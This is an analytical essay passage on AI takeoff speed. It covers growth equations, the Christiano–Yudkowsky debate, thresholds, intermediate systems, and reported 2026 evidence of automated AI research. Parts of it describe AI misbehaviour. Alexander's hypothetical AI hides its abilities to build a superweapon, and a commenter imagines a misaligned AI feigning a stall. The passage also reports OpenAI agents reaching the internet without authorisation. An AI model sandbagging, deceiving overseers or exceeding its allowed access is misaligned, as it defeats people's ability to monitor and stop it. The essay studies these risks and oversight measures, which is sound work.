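where a is the quality of AI, h the rate at which people improve it, and r a measure of how strongly AI contributes to its own improvement. Suppose that a starts at zero, h is 1 unit a year and r is 0.5 a year. After t years, a is 2(e^(t/2) − 1), progress is e^(t/2) times as fast as at the start, and AI's share of it is 1 − e^(−t/2).

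| Years | Quality of AI | Speed of progress, relative to the start | AI's share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 39% |
| 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 63% |
| 4 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 86% |
| 6 | 38.2 | 20.1 | 95% |

AI overtakes people as the main source of progress after 1.4 years, when progress is only twice as fast as it was at the start. AI's share of progress takes 4.4 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Every quantity in the table changes smoothly, so the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress is a crossover.

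The speed of progress doubles every 1.4 years from the beginning, although the curve looks straight at first and the reader described it as a straight line that turns into an exponential. If we add 2 to every value of a, the curve becomes an exact exponential, which has the same shape everywhere. The apparent turning point therefore depends on where we put the zero of the scale.

### Growth that speeds up without limit

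Christiano attributes the exponential to the equation's implausible form. He expects something closer to hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The simplest case is f′ = f², where f is the level of technology or output and f′ is its rate of change. The solution is f = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at a fixed date T.

If T is ten years away, f doubles in the first five years and again in the next two and a half. After nine years it is 10 times its starting value. It reaches 100 times with 36 days left and 1,000 times with less than four days left. Yet f rises smoothly until T, passing through every value on the way. The solution has a singularity at T, but any real process would run out of energy, materials or discoveries before then.

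Christiano estimated that AI research done by people doubles efficiency about once a year, and that efficiency would double every six months once AI did most of the work. He expected roughly hyperbolic growth after that. If each later doubling took half as long as the previous one, the entire series would last 12 months from the start of the six-month doubling, or 20 months if each took 70% as long. The takeoff that people call Christiano's "slow" takeoff can therefore be extremely fast near its end.

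Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Growth of the form f′ = f² is slow by this test, because the four-year doubling ends four years before T, the time at which f becomes infinite, and the one-year doubling begins two years before T. Growth of the form f′ = f⁴ is fast, because the one-year doubling begins about 1.1 years before T, while the four-year doubling is still under way. Both curves are smooth until T, so a fast takeoff by this test doesn't require a jump. According to Alexander, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

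### A threshold for self-improvement

Christiano also argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will exist before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new fissions each fission causes, and he pointed to "a very huge gap in output behavior" between k = 0.999 and k = 1.001.

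The transition at k = 1 is exact but continuous, and it has the same mathematics as Huberman and Hogg's 1987 tree of processes. Just above k = 1, a chain is still very unlikely to go on forever. If the number of new fissions caused by each fission follows a Poisson distribution, the chance is about 0.2% at k = 1.001.

The gap Yudkowsky describes also takes many generations to become large. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, 100 generations leave about 905 on average at k = 0.999 and 1,105 at k = 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the averages are less than one and about 22 million. Ten thousand neutron generations take one second if each lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, but 10,000 generations of AI systems would take more than 800 years if each took a month. For self-improvement to be sudden, k has to rise well above 1, or the generations have to be very short.

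Alexander doubts that the comparison fits AI, because he sees nothing in AI that corresponds to the neutrons a reactor loses. He suggests instead imagining Elon Musk with a computer he can edit in place of his brain. If Musk needs a year to find a first improvement to his own intelligence, the next might take longer, because he has already found the easiest one, or less time, because he is now smarter.

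The outcome depends heavily on which effect is stronger. If the first improvement takes one year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the formula allows infinitely many improvements within ten years. If each takes 10% more time, it allows only seven. The early record is almost the same in both cases, since the first two improvements take 1.9 years in the first case and 2.1 years in the second.

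There is still no jump at the boundary between them. If each improvement takes 1% less time than the last, the infinite series takes 100 years instead of ten, and that total grows without limit as the percentage approaches zero. For a long time, a world just past the threshold would look much like one just short of it.

### An engine that needs its last part

A better defence of the argument proposes a specifically first-order mechanism. One reader of the debate compared Yudkowsky's idea of general intelligence to a steam locomotive with a part missing. People can push the locomotive at perhaps 1 km/h. When they fit the part, it accelerates to 100 km/h, and no version runs steadily at 20 km/h. Yudkowsky similarly argued that a system built on 19 of 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability.

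Another reader answered that the history of steam engines supports Christiano. Early engines were so heavy and inefficient that they could only pump water, and it took decades of improvement before one could move its own weight. The comparison with a missing part works only if there is no worse version of the part. If the parts can improve gradually and their qualities multiply, the engine's output rises steeply but smoothly, like the success rate on a task with many steps.

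A small change to the growth equation can produce a true jump. Suppose that people add h to AI's research ability a, that ability declines at the rate a as existing methods run out of easy problems, and that AI itself adds almost nothing until a is fairly large:

da/dt = h − a + 3a²/(1 + a²).

If a starts at zero and h is 0.08, a settles at 0.13. As h increases, this low level rises slowly to 0.18 at h = 0.086. Beyond that point the low level no longer exists, and a can settle only at about 2.7. A metastable phase changes in the same way when its minimum disappears. Even if people later stop contributing altogether, a falls only to 2.6, because AI now sustains its own progress.

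The level at which a settles jumps, but a takes time to reach it. With h = 0.09, a takes about 26 units of time to reach 0.3 and about 5 more to reach 2. The whole change therefore takes about three decades if the unit is a year, or about a month if it is a day. A first-order mechanism is compatible with either timescale, so the argument needs separate evidence about how quickly AI research proceeds.

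The argument also needs evidence that AI contributes almost nothing to research until several abilities are in place together, just as a node belongs to a 3-core only if at least three of its neighbours do. Alexander finds this implausible. He notes that in some laboratories interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems, so some levels of intelligence are enough for two thirds of AI research but not all of it. He adds that after a long period of gradual progress, people need positive evidence before they expect a huge jump soon.

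The demand for evidence is fair, but steady progress so far is weak evidence against this kind of sudden jump. Before a first-order transition, measurements of the old phase need not show how close the new one is. In Alexander's summary of the debate, Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, so their predictions agree until then. We would learn more from evidence about the mechanism, such as how much partly capable systems contribute to research, than from another smooth trend.

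### Smooth on which measure?

Yudkowsky has another reply that doesn't depend on a jump in AI's underlying ability. He argues that even if some measure of progress turns out to have been smooth, people may not recognise in advance which measure matters or which of its values are dangerous. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Tripling from 5 to 15 gets it a paper in a minor journal, while tripling from 66 to 200 lets it transform society.

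The same disagreement came up over GPT-3. In a comment that Alexander quotes, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, answered that nobody could have said in advance at what perplexity a model would become useful. People couldn't use the smooth trend in perplexity to predict what the next model would be able to do.

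"Phase change" sometimes refers to a threshold of this kind. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum question about why gradual progress would still be dangerous, quotes a message from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris to Yudkowsky. Shlegeris attributes to Yudkowsky the view that there is "a crucial phase change" between AIs that cannot take over and AIs that can, however gradually they improve. The magnetic latch has a similar threshold, since it first holds the door at a point where the iron undergoes no transition.

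This is a serious reason to worry about gradual progress, but it rests on what AI systems could do to people at a certain level of ability. The physics of phase transitions does not strengthen it. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky should name a measure of impact he does care about. Christiano was willing to predict gradual change in the jobs done by AI, the money people pay for it, and any existing benchmark.

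Such measures can still miss progress. Alexander describes an AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months. It wants to build a superweapon that requires an IQ of 800, so its best strategy is to hide its abilities for a year. Regulation could also keep useful systems out of the economy while more dangerous ones improve in the laboratory. In both cases observers would see a sudden change even if ability had grown smoothly.

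### What intermediate systems are good for

In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit (2022) argues that the difference between a jump and a steep slope matters, even though the two can look the same from a distance. On a slope, there are always systems in between, such as AIs that try to deceive people but are bad at it. Developers can test safety methods on these systems, and the systems' failures may convince others that the problem is real. If developers keep testing a model for deception during training, they can notice when its skill at deception begins to rise, and then slow down or stop.

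One commenter on the post imagined a new algorithm that takes a day to reach the level of a preschool child and another day to become superintelligent. Its progress would be continuous, but the commenter doubted that this would help anyone. Kulveit replied that the developers could still stop it if they had already set up fast enough oversight. Another commenter warned that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving around human level.

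A slope is more useful the more often developers test. In this example, hourly tests would give them about 24 chances to intervene on the second day. A weekly test would have a six-in-seven chance of missing that day, so developers relying on it would probably see only a jump. This supports another commenter's view that a continuous change is as bad as a jump if it happens faster than people can respond.

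Kulveit also separates progress in calendar time from progress in learning time. A leap between two releases may look smaller when plotted against training effort. He does not claim that continuity makes AI safe. Even if developers almost perfectly aligned each human-level system, people could still gradually lose power and their understanding of events.

### Reasons to expect a jump near human level

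Anyone arguing for a sudden takeoff has to explain why AI capability in particular should jump, since large discontinuities are rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts reviewed several explanations in 2018 and found none of them convincing, though it called the matter an open question.

One explanation is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. AI Impacts notes that this is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, but it could feel like one if growth became fast enough. It objects that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world. This is a reason for low initial odds, but it would be a weaker one if measurements showed a strong and lasting loop in AI research.

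Another explanation is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, whose discovery could bring a large gain at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things without causing large discontinuities, so anyone who holds this view needs a reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple. If deep learning is already that algorithm, the remaining work is mostly to supply more computing power, which one might expect to produce gradual progress.

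Suppose there were a threshold in usefulness, so that guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres a second. Manufacturers whose guns reached 100 metres a second would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to cross the threshold. Bullet speed might then jump, but value for money would hardly change. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they brought a jump in explosive power per kilogram but not an obvious one in cost-effectiveness.

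This reasoning is persuasive only if people know roughly where the threshold is, because otherwise they cannot spend in proportion to the reward. Gwern argued that even the developers of language models could not have predicted which abilities would come with which perplexity scores. Competition should therefore smooth out the gains that companies can foresee, but other gains may still come as a surprise.

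AI Impacts also considers whether AI might become much more valuable when it goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better. But people differ widely in skill, and an AI's advantage over them varies from task to task, so AI will pass different people at different times on different tasks. The total value of the work that AI can do may therefore rise smoothly, even if AI takes over each task abruptly.

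### The evidence from AI research in 2026

By 2026 there was direct evidence of how much AI contributed to its own development. On 28 September more than 20 researchers published a paper warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports Anthropic data from the paper. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

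These figures count against the strictest version of the missing-part argument, in which AI contributes nothing to AI research until it can do all of it. The company reported them itself, and the work that AI still could not do may have been the most important. But AI systems that could do only part of the research clearly existed and were useful.

Two values, 1% and 26%, are not enough to tell whether the increase was gradual or sudden. A smooth S-shaped curve through them would pass through about 4% in May, 8% in June and 15% in July, but a jump in July would also fit both values.

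Equal increases in AI's share of the work can also produce very different gains in speed. In the equation da/dt = h + ra, progress is 1/(1 − s) times as fast as people alone could make it, where s is AI's share of progress. If a share of the work counted as an equal share of progress, a 26% share would make progress about 1.35 times as fast, an 80% share five times, and a 99% share 100 times. An increase from 1% to 26% would then add about a third to the speed, while an increase from 74% to 99%, also 25 percentage points, would multiply it by 26. A steady rise in AI's share could therefore lead to a very abrupt acceleration near the end, with no jump at any point.

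Real research has other limits. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the paper calls an explosion far from certain and lists shortages of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and long training runs among the things that could prevent it. For example, if a ten-month development cycle includes a two-month training run that nobody can shorten, automating everything else can make the cycle at most five times faster.

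In one of the authors' scenarios, a year's worth of advances happens within weeks. If that takes four weeks, progress has to be 13 times as fast. By the simple formula, AI's share would have to exceed 92%, and developers would also need to shorten the training run in the example. Stan reports a tentative extrapolation in the paper that by the middle of 2028, AI could automate research projects that take months. Both claims are about speed, and neither depends on what kind of transition occurs, if any.

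The authors also expect that once AI reaches expert level in research, a single developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. This resembles an older argument that the first human-level AI will cause a jump because companies can copy it so cheaply. AI Impacts answered that companies can already make as many copies of the slightly worse system before it. Copying only enlarges an existing gap between two successive systems. The Anthropic figures suggest that some such predecessors were already in use in 2026, though they don't show how large the last step to expert level will be.

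By then, intermediate systems had also given warnings of the kind Kulveit hoped for. Stan reports that about 1,200 internal OpenAI agents reached the internet without authorisation, and that the company later paused training of its most capable models. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most had caused no known real-world harm. Developers had evidently received warnings while they could still stop training, but such warnings do not show how sharply capability will rise next.

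The paper warns that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". It says governments should be able to see how much of AI research has been automated, and to pause or slow that process. Monthly figures from several companies, and measures of how fast their research advances, would show whether a rising share of automated work speeds up progress and whether the increase is steady.
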